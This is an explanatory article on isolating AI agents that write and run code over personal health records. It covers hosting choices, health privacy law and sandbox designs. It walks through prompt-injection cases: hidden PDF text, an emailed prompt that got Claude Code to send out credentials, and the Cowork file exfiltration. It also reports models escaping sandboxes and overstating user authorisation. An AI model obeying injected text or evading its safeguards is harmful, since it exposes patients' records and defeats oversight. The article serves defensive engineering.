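# Sandboxing AI agents that run code on personal health data

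## What these agents do with health records and what can go wrong

A personal health agent is software that answers questions about one person's health data, such as steps and sleep recorded by a watch, blood test results, or hospital records. The user asks in ordinary language, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) works towards an answer. Language models make mistakes when they calculate over long tables, so many of these systems let the model write a short program, run it on the data and use the result. The system is called an *agent* because the model works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again. An ordinary program, the *orchestrator*, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results.

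A *generated script* is a program that the model writes during a session. No engineer has reviewed it, since it did not exist until the user asked a question, and it can access health information that the user may not have shared with close family. Builders therefore run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. To set those limits, they need some idea of what an agent does with the records and how it can fail.

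### One question from start to finish

*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind, Google's Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA). PHIA works on two tables per user. One has a row for each day, with entries such as minutes of sleep, bedtime and step count, and the other has a row for each activity, such as a 5 km run. The model has two tools, a web search and a sandbox where it can run Python code with pandas, a popular library for handling tables. It repeats a cycle of Thought, Act and Observe, taken from an earlier design called ReAct. In each cycle, the model writes a plan, sends a command to a tool and receives the output as text. It stops when it has enough information to answer.

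In one published example, the user asks how to feel more awake and energetic during the day. The model plans to look up general recommendations and then examine the user's sleep. A web search returns advice to sleep seven to nine hours, exercise outside and manage stress. The model then writes a few lines of pandas code to average the column of sleep minutes and calculate nights shorter than seven hours as a percentage of all rows. The sandbox runs the code and returns 446.08 and 30.00. From these, the model works out that the user averages about 7.4 hours of sleep, within the recommended range, but gets less than seven hours on 30% of nights. The final answer cites the 30% figure and recommends more sleep and regular exercise.

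In this exchange, the model received only the two figures, not the sleep table. Merrill and colleagues count this as a privacy advantage, because the results the model receives are "generally aggregated information or trends". But a script that prints rows instead of averaging them would send raw records back by the same route, and even averages may not protect a person.

### Why the agent runs code at all

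The argument for using code is based on a test with 4,000 factual questions. Two experts wrote templates that generated each question together with a reference program to compute the correct answer. A typical question was on how many of the last seven days the user walked more than 5,000 steps. Merrill and colleagues generated data for synthetic users from the anonymised records of 30,000 people with Fitbit or Pixel watches. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference to two digits of precision.

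The same underlying model scored 22% when it was given the table as text and could not run code, 74% with a single attempt at writing code, and 84% as the full agent, which worked in a loop and could search the web. GPT-4 scored 53.6% without running code, using a prompt that other researchers had designed for watch data. Most of the improvement came from running code. The loop added ten points, partly because the agent could sometimes read an error message and fix its own script.

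These 2024 results are for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model several generations old, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of a current product. The reason for running code is less dated than the scores. PHIA's successor, the Personal Health Agent, appeared in *Nature* on 21 October 2026, and *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) still says that questions about personal data require numerical precision and code execution.

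The newer system divides the work among three specialised agents. A data science agent handles the numbers, a domain expert agent supplies medical context, and a health coach agent helps the user set goals. Another language model, which Heydari and colleagues call an orchestrator, splits up the question, assigns the parts and merges the replies. After each turn, it updates a memory of the user's goals, preferences and earlier findings.

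The data science agent first writes an analysis plan in plain language, based on the question and a summary of the available tables (column names, data types and summary statistics). The plan specifies which period to cover, which rows to filter out and which statistical test to apply. The agent then turns the plan into Python code, which runs in a sandbox. If the code crashes, the model receives the question, the plan and the error message and tries again.

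The domain expert agent has access to more sources. It receives the user's question, watch data and medical records, which in this study were blood test results. It can search the web, a US government library of biomedical research and a public database of population statistics, and it too has a Python sandbox.

Health experts who compared the systems on overall quality ranked the Personal Health Agent first in 66.7% of conversations and PHIA in 12.6%. The Personal Health Agent averaged 6.5 language model calls and 205 seconds per reply, compared with 3.0 calls and 36 seconds for PHIA. The extra calls also matter for security, because each is another point where the same model may receive both personal records and text from elsewhere.

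### A data breach and a wrong conclusion

The two most important harms are data breaches and wrong conclusions. In a data breach, records or facts inferred from them reach someone who is not entitled to them. Moving the data out is called *exfiltration*. A wrong conclusion does harm when a user or clinician relies on a false statement the agent makes about someone's health.

Health data makes a breach worse because the damage is hard to undo. A diagnosis can't be replaced the way a stolen card number can. An employer, an insurer or a former partner can use the information years later, and some of it, such as an inherited condition, concerns relatives who never used the product. The potential harm also grows with the number of people whose records an agent can reach. PHIA reads one person's tables, but Merrill and colleagues point to agents that write code against hospitals' electronic records,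 where a single carelessly written query can cover many patients.

Wrong conclusions are harder to notice, as the sleep script in the example above shows. In pandas, its average leaves out nights with a blank entry, but its percentage divides by every row. Suppose a table has 30 rows, of which 9 are short nights and 6 are blank because the watch was charging. The script returns 30%, but 9 of the 24 nights that the watch recorded were short, which is 37.5%. Nothing in the published example indicates that this user's table had gaps, but Merrill and colleagues deliberately built gaps into their synthetic data because real watch data has them.

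A mistake of this kind, where a script runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer, is a *silent error*. The retry loop in the Personal Health Agent offers little protection against silent errors, since it stops once a script runs and produces a number. The planning stage offers more protection. On a rubric for whether a plan dealt with missing or insufficient data, plain Gemini scored 5.3% and the data science agent scored 66.5%, which still leaves a good deal uncaught.

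People act on health figures by training harder, changing a dose or putting off an appointment. Even a correct calculation can lead to bad advice. Merrill and colleagues note that PHIA suggested more intense cardio to one user, which might not suit someone with congestive heart failure. Raters judged more than 99% of PHIA's answers harmless, but they were familiar with watches and fitness data, and no health experts checked the advice.

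In the later study, five clinicians reviewed health summaries that the domain expert agent wrote for 30 participants from their watch data, laboratory results and other information. They found no or minimal potential for harm in 83% of the summaries, potential for mild harm in 15% and potential for moderate to severe harm in 2%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with PHIA, but these figures are more relevant to anyone who plans to let an agent interpret laboratory results.

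A sandbox helps protect against a breach but does very little to prevent a wrong conclusion. A script that miscounts nights of short sleep will make the same mistake inside a sandbox. Breaches and wrong conclusions need separate controls, and a product can have good controls for one but not the other.

### Users, models and outsiders

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the security risks of agents by whether they begin with the user, the model, or an outside attacker. The same division works for agents that handle health records.

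Users can cause harm on purpose or through carelessness. Someone who shares a tablet with a partner might ask the agent about the partner's test results. A clinic employee might ask which patients had an abnormal result, receive a list with names, and save it in a folder that everyone in the building can open.

Users can also give an agent someone else's harmful instructions without realising it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had entered the request. In Anthropic's assessment, only limits on which files the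 agent can reach and where it can send data would have stopped it. A patient who copies a "better prompt for your lab results" from a forum faces much the same risk.

The model can also take a harmful step that nobody requested. Suppose a patient asks how her cholesterol has changed over ten years, but the table the agent is allowed to read covers only two. The model might find a database password in a configuration file, use it to fetch the older results, and retrieve other patients' rows along with hers. This example is invented, but Anthropic has seen Claude models do something similar by escaping a sandbox to complete a task.

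Better models misread situations less often, but they are also better at getting around unwritten restrictions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These events made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs and served the user's task rather than a separate aim, but a workaround that serves one user can still expose another person's health records.

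An outsider can attack the system without an account if the agent reads something they wrote. Suppose a patient uploads a lab report as a PDF that contains a line of white text on a white background, which the patient can't see. The line is an instruction to send the patient's other records to an outside address. The software that extracts text from the PDF passes this line to the model with the rest of the report. If the model wrongly treats the line as an instruction to follow, the result is *prompt injection*. This can happen because the user's question, the records and the output of tools all reach the model as text, with no reliable marking of which parts are commands and which are data.

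The Personal Health Agent processes laboratory results in PDF form and reads pages from the open web, so both routes exist in published designs. An attacker also doesn't need to pick a victim. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes that compromises every agent that summarises it. Similarly, a web page about tiredness could reach every health agent that searches for the topic. Stored memory can prolong the effect, since an instruction saved there loads again at the next session. Attackers may also have aims other than theft. A hidden instruction to describe a raised value as normal produces a wrong conclusion even if no data is stolen.

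### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An outsider can use an injected instruction to steal records only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that the outsider can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, although the instruction may still confuse a model that cannot send information out.

In an incident with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, the conditions occurred together even though the product already had strong isolation. The agent ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could open only the folder the user had selected. It could connect only to destinations on an *allowlist*, which included Anthropic's own service because the product cannot function without it.

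Outside researchers found and reported the weakness. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted addresses. Anthropic comments that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the data got out. If the folder had held medical letters instead of office documents, this would have been a health data breach.

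All three conditions are common in health agents. Working with private records is the purpose of these products. Outside content arrives from laboratories, other clinics, device makers and websites, and it can be unsafe even when the connection is trustworthy. A hospital's official data feed may be secure from end to end and still deliver a free-text note that a stranger typed. Agents can also send data out through requests that look harmless. In the PHIA example, the search query only repeated the user's question, but the model writes such queries, and once it has read a laboratory value it can put that value into the next one. The domain expert agent in the newer system meets all three conditions by itself, because it takes in records, reads web pages and sends out queries.

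Heydari and colleagues recommend that future deployments restrict health searches to curated sources, such as the World Health Organization and PubMed, to improve the quality of the evidence. The restriction would also reduce the amount of text that an attacker can influence. But of the three conditions, the ability to send data out is usually the one that a builder can remove with the least disruption, because a script that averages a column of sleep minutes, for example, doesn't need internet access.

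### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions, but some attacks still succeed. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, roughly 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, and the success rate rose to about 5 to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt along the way. Anthropic concludes that defences inside the model will never be fully effective and cannot be the only protection.

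Newer models do better on tests of this type. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, was tested on a different Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and a pool of 1,804 attacks. The attacks came from public competitions that Gray Swan runs regularly, one of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. Attackers succeeded in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% within 15 attempts. On the benchmark's coding tasks, they succeeded in 0.3% of cases within 15 attempts.

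A second test in the same Anthropic document had very different results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows how often it succeeded against four models with extended reasoning switched on. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
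|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, since the attacker practised on the same scenarios in which it was scored, and real attackers rarely get that chance. When a cybersecurity or biology safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the runs without probes, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A builder who chooses a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out which other models may answer in its place.

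Later releases do not appear to have changed the situation much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The weakness is also common across the industry. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarises a competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from several developers. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

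Even the lowest of these rates would not amount to a boundary, partly because one attack can reach many agents. If a hidden instruction works one time in a thousand and a thousand agents read the page that contains it, the attacker can expect about one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%. The attacker loses almost nothing from the 999 failures, and they don't help the person whose records leak.

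A measured attack success rate also depends as much on the attacks used as on the model. On coding tasks, the rate for Fable 5.1 and its fallback went from 0.3% within 15 attempts to 56.87% of all attempts when a trained attacker replaced the fixed collection. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A limit in the surrounding system can hold even when injected text misleads the model. If a password never enters the sandbox, no script running there can send it out. Such limits can have faults, as the Cowork incident showed, but an engineer can find and fix them, whereas nobody can list in advance all the sentences that might mislead a model.

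Heydari and colleagues at Google describe the Personal Health Agent as a research prototype for consumer wellness. They write that their research set-up ran generated code in a sandbox, but that real-world deployment "requires systematic code validation and standardized privacy and security controls", citing the US health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as examples.

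## Deciding where the records, the code and the model run

A health agent has three parts that each need a location: the records, the sandbox that runs the scripts, and the language model that writes them. These parts are often on different computers owned by different organisations. A hospital might keep records in its own database, run scripts on a server beside it, and send requests to a model at a technology company.

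Whatever a script prints goes back to the model, so if an outside company hosts the model, that company receives the output. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't keep health data private if the output goes to a company with no right to see it.

The model receives more than final results. In Google's Personal Health Agent, it also gets table summaries and error messages. Python error messages often include the value that caused the error, so a script converting a column of test results to numbers may stop with a message that contains "HIV positive".

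*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in agents that write software. OpenAI's Codex runs its tasks in a cloud sandbox without internet access, and Claude Code limits which folders and servers its commands can reach. In both products, the model still receives the raw contents of the files it is allowed to open.

### Everything on the user's device

Keeping the records, the code and the model on the user's phone or laptop removes the need for an outside host. The developer needs no contract with a model provider, and a break-in at the developer can't expose the records because the developer never held them. The device still needs a sandbox, since a generated script could otherwise read the user's other files. A web search can still send health details off the device.

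The main drawback of running the model locally is that it is weaker. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, has 235 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up about 235 gigabytes, far more memory than a phone has. Yu and colleagues write that local systems don't plan as well as the leading cloud models, especially on tasks with many steps.

A weaker model is also likely to write more faulty scripts, so moving the model to the device can lower the risk of a breach but raise the risk of a wrong conclusion. Builders can measure the loss of accuracy before they commit, using the kind of test that Merrill and colleagues ran on PHIA.

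### Everything inside the hospital

A hospital can run much larger models than a phone can. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B on a server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, and physicians open it in Epic, the hospital's record system. For each question, the software gives the model the patient's age, allergies, conditions and medicines, followed by up to 20 documents from the record.

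The core of the system needs no internet connection. The hospital copied selected parts of PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, onto its own servers, so the model can search the literature without sending queries outside. The assistant has one outside connection, to a Microsoft cloud service that stores the hospital's internal procedures, and it goes through a gateway restricted to administrative content.

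Griot and colleagues report that no patient data leaves by this route. A hospital that copies the design should still check the search queries for patient details. This kind of search first converts the query into a list of numbers, but that doesn't protect the details enough. Yu and colleagues cite research that reconstructed approximate sentences from such numbers.

Twenty-eight senior physicians from nine specialties tried the assistant for a month. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it out. The group held 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and 561 of them used it at least once a week.

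This study is good evidence that a hospital can host a large model for its own staff. It did not test code sandboxing, because the assistant retrieved documents and wrote text but did not run generated scripts. The study also provides little evidence about accuracy. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure clinical outcomes, and the pilot physicians rated only 47 of 815 replies, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was missing information. In one case, the assistant left out pathology results because the software had not indexed them correctly.

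The server cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues consider out of reach for most hospitals, although Saint-Luc also uses it for clinical coding, model training and research. It can handle about two requests per second, well above what routine clinical use should need. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model would cost less than $50,000, and that such models do about as well on many retrieval and summary tasks. Writing analysis code is a different task, so a hospital that wants a data agent would have to test whether a smaller model does it correctly.

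The hospital also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Saint-Luc runs its own tests on each new model, then has a group of physicians try it on real cases before the rest of the staff get it.

Local hosting doesn't protect against employees who snoop in records or instructions hidden in imported letters. Saint-Luc relies on Epic's permissions to limit what employees can see. When a physician opens the assistant, Epic issues a temporary key that covers only the selected patient's data that the physician may already view. Hidden instructions remain possible because the assistant reads documents, often PDFs, from other care providers in the Brussels region. The assistant has no internet connection, so there are few ways for such an instruction to send data out.

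### Records and sandbox inside, model outside

An organisation that can't run a large model itself can rent one and keep the records and the sandbox in its own network. The full tables stay there, but the provider receives whatever the model reads, and the privacy of that data depends on the provider's conduct and on the contract.

That contract needs to cover questions, table summaries, script output and error messages, including how long the provider keeps them and which of its staff can read them. Providers may want access to some of this material to monitor safety or diagnose failures, as Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. The contract should also name any model that may answer in place of the usual one.

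Some organisations run software that removes names, addresses and numbers before text leaves the network. Yu and colleagues find that this software misses identifiers specific to one field and leaves the structure of the data intact, which can be enough to identify someone. They also find that it usually treats each request separately. One script might return a patient's decade of birth, the next a postcode district and the next a rare diagnosis. The provider receives all three, even though none identifies the patient alone.

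### A remote model that plans without the records

In PlanTwin, a system built by Yu and colleagues, the remote model never receives the raw data. It plans from an abstract description, and local software does all the work on the real files.

The local software first extracts the facts that matter for planning. It removes identifying details, replaces specific values with broader categories, and puts the result into a fixed format that allows no free text. The remote model receives this description and a list of permitted operations, and replies with a plan built from those operations. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real data, and cleans the result before anything goes back. The gatekeeper also keeps a disclosure budget for each object in the description, which limits how much a long series of requests can reveal.

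For a question about sleep, the remote model might receive only a description of the data: a table of daily measurements with a date column, a duration column and some gaps. It could request an average and the share of days below a threshold, and local code would calculate both. Then either the remote model receives the two figures and explains them to the user, or a smaller local model writes the answer.

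Yu and colleagues define their privacy goals as limits on what the model's host can guess. The host's chance of identifying an object should be at most 1/*k* + *δ*, where *k* is the number of objects that share a description and *δ* is a small allowance. If 20 patients share a description and *δ* is 0.01, the host should have at most a 6% chance of picking the right one.

Another goal is to limit the host's ability to tell that the same object appears in two sessions. Yu and colleagues compare the probability that the host declares a match when the object is the same with the probability that it declares one when the object is different. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second should be at most *ε*. If the ratio is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the host's verdict gives no information about whether the object is the same. Both limits depend on assumptions about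 how common each description is and how much the gatekeeper discloses.

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 tasks in ten domains with four remote models. None of the items the test counted as sensitive reached a remote model, and the full system lost less than 2.2% in usefulness. PlanTwin's motivating examples are source code, files and credentials, so a health product would need its own test.

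Yu and colleagues accept that the structure of a description can reveal sensitive facts, and they do not expect to eliminate this leak. The leak is worse for health data, where the existence of a table of methadone doses is sensitive even if every row stays hidden.

The design also limits the flexibility that makes agents useful. The remote model can choose only from a fixed list of operations, so it can't write a new script for an unusual question. If the operations are too broad, the local software does most of the reasoning. If they are too narrow, the model has to make many requests, each of which discloses a little more information.

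### Secure research environments

Researchers who study the health records of whole populations already use a setup that suits generated code fairly well. In a *secure research environment*, also called a trusted research environment, approved users bring their code to the data, and only checked results may leave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for hazardous virus data. Its working examples come from health research and include OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

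These environments typically follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The operator vets each user and project, and stores only the variables the work needs. Code runs in isolated virtual machines or containers (a lighter way of separating programs on one computer), and users can't install packages freely. Someone independent of the project checks the results. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the approach works at scale and keeps the data useful, although the existing examples don't include large AI training runs.

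The output check is designed for a person who works inside the environment and asks to take out a table at the end. An agent with a remote model would send results out at every turn of its loop, and human checkers could hardly keep up. The environment would therefore need to host the model too.

If the model can't run in the environment that holds the records, an outside model can write a script using made-up rows with the same columns, without access to the real data. The researcher then submits the finished script to run in that environment. This is slower, and the model can't adjust the script when the real data contains something unexpected, such as a laboratory that changed its units halfway through a year.

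### Cloud hardware that encrypts memory in use

Organisations routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. A cloud company's administrators, or an intruder who controls the host computer, could then read it from memory. *Confidential computing* uses processors that keep a protected virtual machine's memory encrypted, so that even the cloud operator can't read it.

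The hardware can also prove which software it started, through a process called *remote attestation*. The processor produces a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the software or its configuration changes, and signs it with a key rooted in the hardware. A hospital can compare this fingerprint with the expected one before it sends any records.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that applies these methods to agents. The model runs on a graphics processor, whose memory the host could read if only the main processor were protected. Omega therefore pairs AMD processors with Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which extend the protection to the model.

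Inside the protected machine, the hardware enforces three levels of privilege. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the orchestrator runs below it and checks each tool call against a written policy, and the agents and the model run at the lowest level. An injected instruction may mislead an agent, but the agent can't rewrite the policy or switch off the checks. Omega also records every action in a tamper-evident log.

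A separate protected machine for each agent would be simpler, but each takes about 18 seconds to start, and one server can hold only about 500. Omega puts many agents in one protected machine and, in tests by Bodea and colleagues, matched the performance of unprotected deployments. The hardware this requires may be a bigger obstacle. Bloomfield and colleagues note that academic researchers do not have broad access to it and that it adds cost and integration work.

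Omega does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware or against side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe, so someone still has to review that code.

Encrypted memory also doesn't stop an agent from sending data out. Shiina and colleagues showed this with synthetic data. A user told a secret to an agent running in a protected machine, asked the agent not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours.

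Their own system, CORDE, would not have blocked that message. Before any user data leaves the protected machine, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can inspect. This added 0.44% to the time per task on a benchmark with frequent calls to outside services. The log makes a leak hard to hide, which helps an investigation, but it can't undo the leak, so an agent in a protected machine needs network limits as much as any other agent.

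### What the law requires and what it leaves open

Health privacy law covers who may receive records in more detail than how to build a sandbox. In the United States, HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, health plans and their *business associates*, which Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024) describes as service providers that perform functions on their behalf. They all need a patient's authorisation to use or disclose the patient's identifiable health information, except for treatment, payment, healthcare operations or another listed purpose.

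A company that hosts a model for a hospital and receives patient data in its prompts fits the description of a business associate, so the hospital needs a business associate contract with the company before sending the first request. The contract permits the company to receive the data, but it doesn't reduce the data that the scripts send.

NCVHS (2026), a federal advisory committee on health data, summarises HIPAA's *minimum necessary* standard as meaning that organisations should request or disclose only the information that the purpose requires. For an agent, this affects which tables a script may open and how much it may print. The standard sets no number of rows or columns, so the builder has to choose limits and be able to justify them. HHS, the US health department, had proposed an exception for some disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual's care, so a builder who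 works for a health plan should check whether the final rule includes it.

The HIPAA Security Rule, which covers the protection of electronic records, has changed little since 2003. Its drafters kept it technology-neutral so that it would not go out of date, and as a result it contains no specific instructions for isolating generated scripts.

HHS proposed a stricter version of the Security Rule in January 2025, in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, reviewed the response in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). It found broad support for mandatory encryption, multi-factor login and network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest). But many of the more than 4,700 comments objected to the cost, the rigid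 wording and the 180-day deadline for most requirements.

The proposal is not yet law, so the existing rule still applies. HHS has moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions and postponed the target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that the new date is a non-binding estimate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones.

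The proposed text would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, as the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) points out. Builders who want more specific standards can look to HHS's guidance on breach notification, which cites particular publications by the US standards institute NIST to define when health information counts as unreadable to an outsider.

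A separate change will move more records into consumer apps. HHS published amendments to the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the GAO review *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that patients will get their records faster. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the new deadline is 15 days and that transfers to personal health apps will be free.

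When a patient chooses a health app herself, its developer usually isn't working for her hospital or insurer. In that case, HIPAA protects the record at the hospital but generally not the copy in the app. Other privacy and consumer protection laws may apply to that copy, but the developer can't assume that a hospital has already decided where it may go.

Saint-Luc, a European hospital, applied the General Data Protection Regulation by consulting its data protection officer and completing a formal impact assessment before launch. The assessment confirmed that no patient data would leave the hospital's infrastructure. This does not establish that the regulation requires on-site hosting. Griot and colleagues say the hospital also chose on-site hosting because vendor services did not allow the customisation and validation it wanted.

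The hospital also notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was using the assistant as an in-house medical device. European device rules allow hospitals to build such tools for their own use if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management. These requirements cover wrong conclusions as well as data breaches, so a hospital that keeps every record on site may still have to show that its agent works properly.

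### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends largely on whose records the agent can reach. A wearable app usually handles data from one person who chose to use it, but a national dataset covers people who may never have heard of the agent. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three common cases.

| Case | Records and sandbox | Model | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer wearable app | On the phone if possible, otherwise on the company's servers with a separate sandbox for each user | A small model on the phone, or a remote model that receives only summary figures, preferably on attested hardware | How much accuracy the small model loses, what a remote host keeps, and whether HIPAA applies |
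| Hospital analyst | Inside the hospital network | On site if the hospital can afford and maintain it, otherwise at a provider under a business associate contract (in the US) | Which script output and error messages may reach the provider |
| Researcher using national records | Inside the secure research environment | Inside the same environment, or outside with made-up data only | Whether the environment can host a model, and who checks the results |

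## Isolating the running code from the machine

A generated script runs on a computer that holds other sensitive data, such as the user's photos, the orchestrator's passwords or other patients' records. How well a sandbox protects this data depends mostly on how much access the script has to the operating system's *kernel*.

### Why a shared kernel matters

The kernel is the central program of an operating system. It controls other programs' access to memory, disks and network connections. To open a file, a Python script makes a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the script's permissions and opens the file if they allow it. Linux has more than 400 system calls.

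Programs on the same computer normally share one kernel. A script that triggers a flaw in the code behind a system call may gain control of the kernel, and then no permission setting on that machine can stop it. A sandbox is therefore stronger if it keeps scripts away from the shared kernel, or at least limits the system calls they can make. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides sandboxes into those that share the computer's kernel, those that rely on a programming language's runtime, and those that give the code a separate kernel.

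The threat can come from the agent itself as well as from a human attacker. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Health agents have much more benign tasks, but the models behind them may have similar skills.

### Limits on an ordinary process

The simplest design runs the model's code inside the orchestrator with Python's `exec` or `eval` function and tries to filter out dangerous commands. NVIDIA's AI red team lists the use of these functions on model output among the most serious and recurring problems it finds. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* explains why filters fail. A filter may block one module that runs system commands but miss another, or miss a route to the same functions through a library. Pandas can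 also open files and web addresses itself. An attacker needs only one overlooked route to give the script access to everything in the orchestrator's memory.

Running the script in a separate process keeps it out of the orchestrator's memory, and the orchestrator can stop it if it takes too long. But a process normally has all the permissions of the account that started it, so a script could read any of the user's files without bypassing any access controls. Coding agents often run commands this way, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. *Sandboxes*, a guide to a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends running code in the tool's own file system only if the whole tool is inside another sandbox.

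Operating-system sandboxes add rules that the kernel enforces. On Linux, *seccomp* blocks chosen system calls, and *Landlock* limits the folders and network ports a process can use. *Bubblewrap* gives a process its own view of the file system, so the script can't see folders the builder leaves out. On macOS, Apple's *Seatbelt* enforces similar rules. To escape, an attacker has to find a gap in the rules or a flaw in the part of the kernel that the script can still reach.

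*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a tool that needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. In ten checks, the tool blocked what its rules prohibited, such as reading a private folder, and allowed what they permitted. Python modules with compiled parts, which pandas needs, also worked. Wang and Zheng do not claim protection against flaws in the kernel. The tool does not start if the kernel is too old to enforce all its rules, which is a good default for a health product too.

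### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network settings. A kernel feature called *control groups* can cap its memory, processor time and number of processes. Containers are convenient because a builder can package Python, pandas and everything else the script needs in one image. But a container still uses the host computer's kernel, so an attacker can escape through a flaw in either the kernel or the container software.

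*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server. It counted four published flaws in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, in the two years to May 2026, and classed all four as escapes. Settings can weaken a container further. Daytona, one of the five products, started its containers in a "privileged" mode that turned off Docker's usual system call filter, and operators couldn't restore the filter without changing Daytona's source code.

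Whether a container is stronger than an operating-system sandbox depends on how the builder configures each one. Prasakis considers containers weaker than small virtual machines, but finds the comparison with Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, much less clear, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel as containers do but enforces a specific policy inside it.

*gVisor*, developed by Google, looks like a container to the builder, but a program called the Sentry receives the script's system calls and answers most of them itself. A filter limits the Sentry to 84 kinds of system call to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to take control of the Sentry and then find a flaw that those 84 calls can reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published flaws in gVisor over the same two years. None was an escape, but two revealed information about the host.

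Because the Sentry reimplements much of Linux, some software runs slowly or not at all. Wang and Zheng mention build tools in particular. Pandas is less of a concern, since a short script that imported pandas and NumPy ran in all five products Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested. Other libraries the agent may use still need testing.

### WebAssembly and virtual machines

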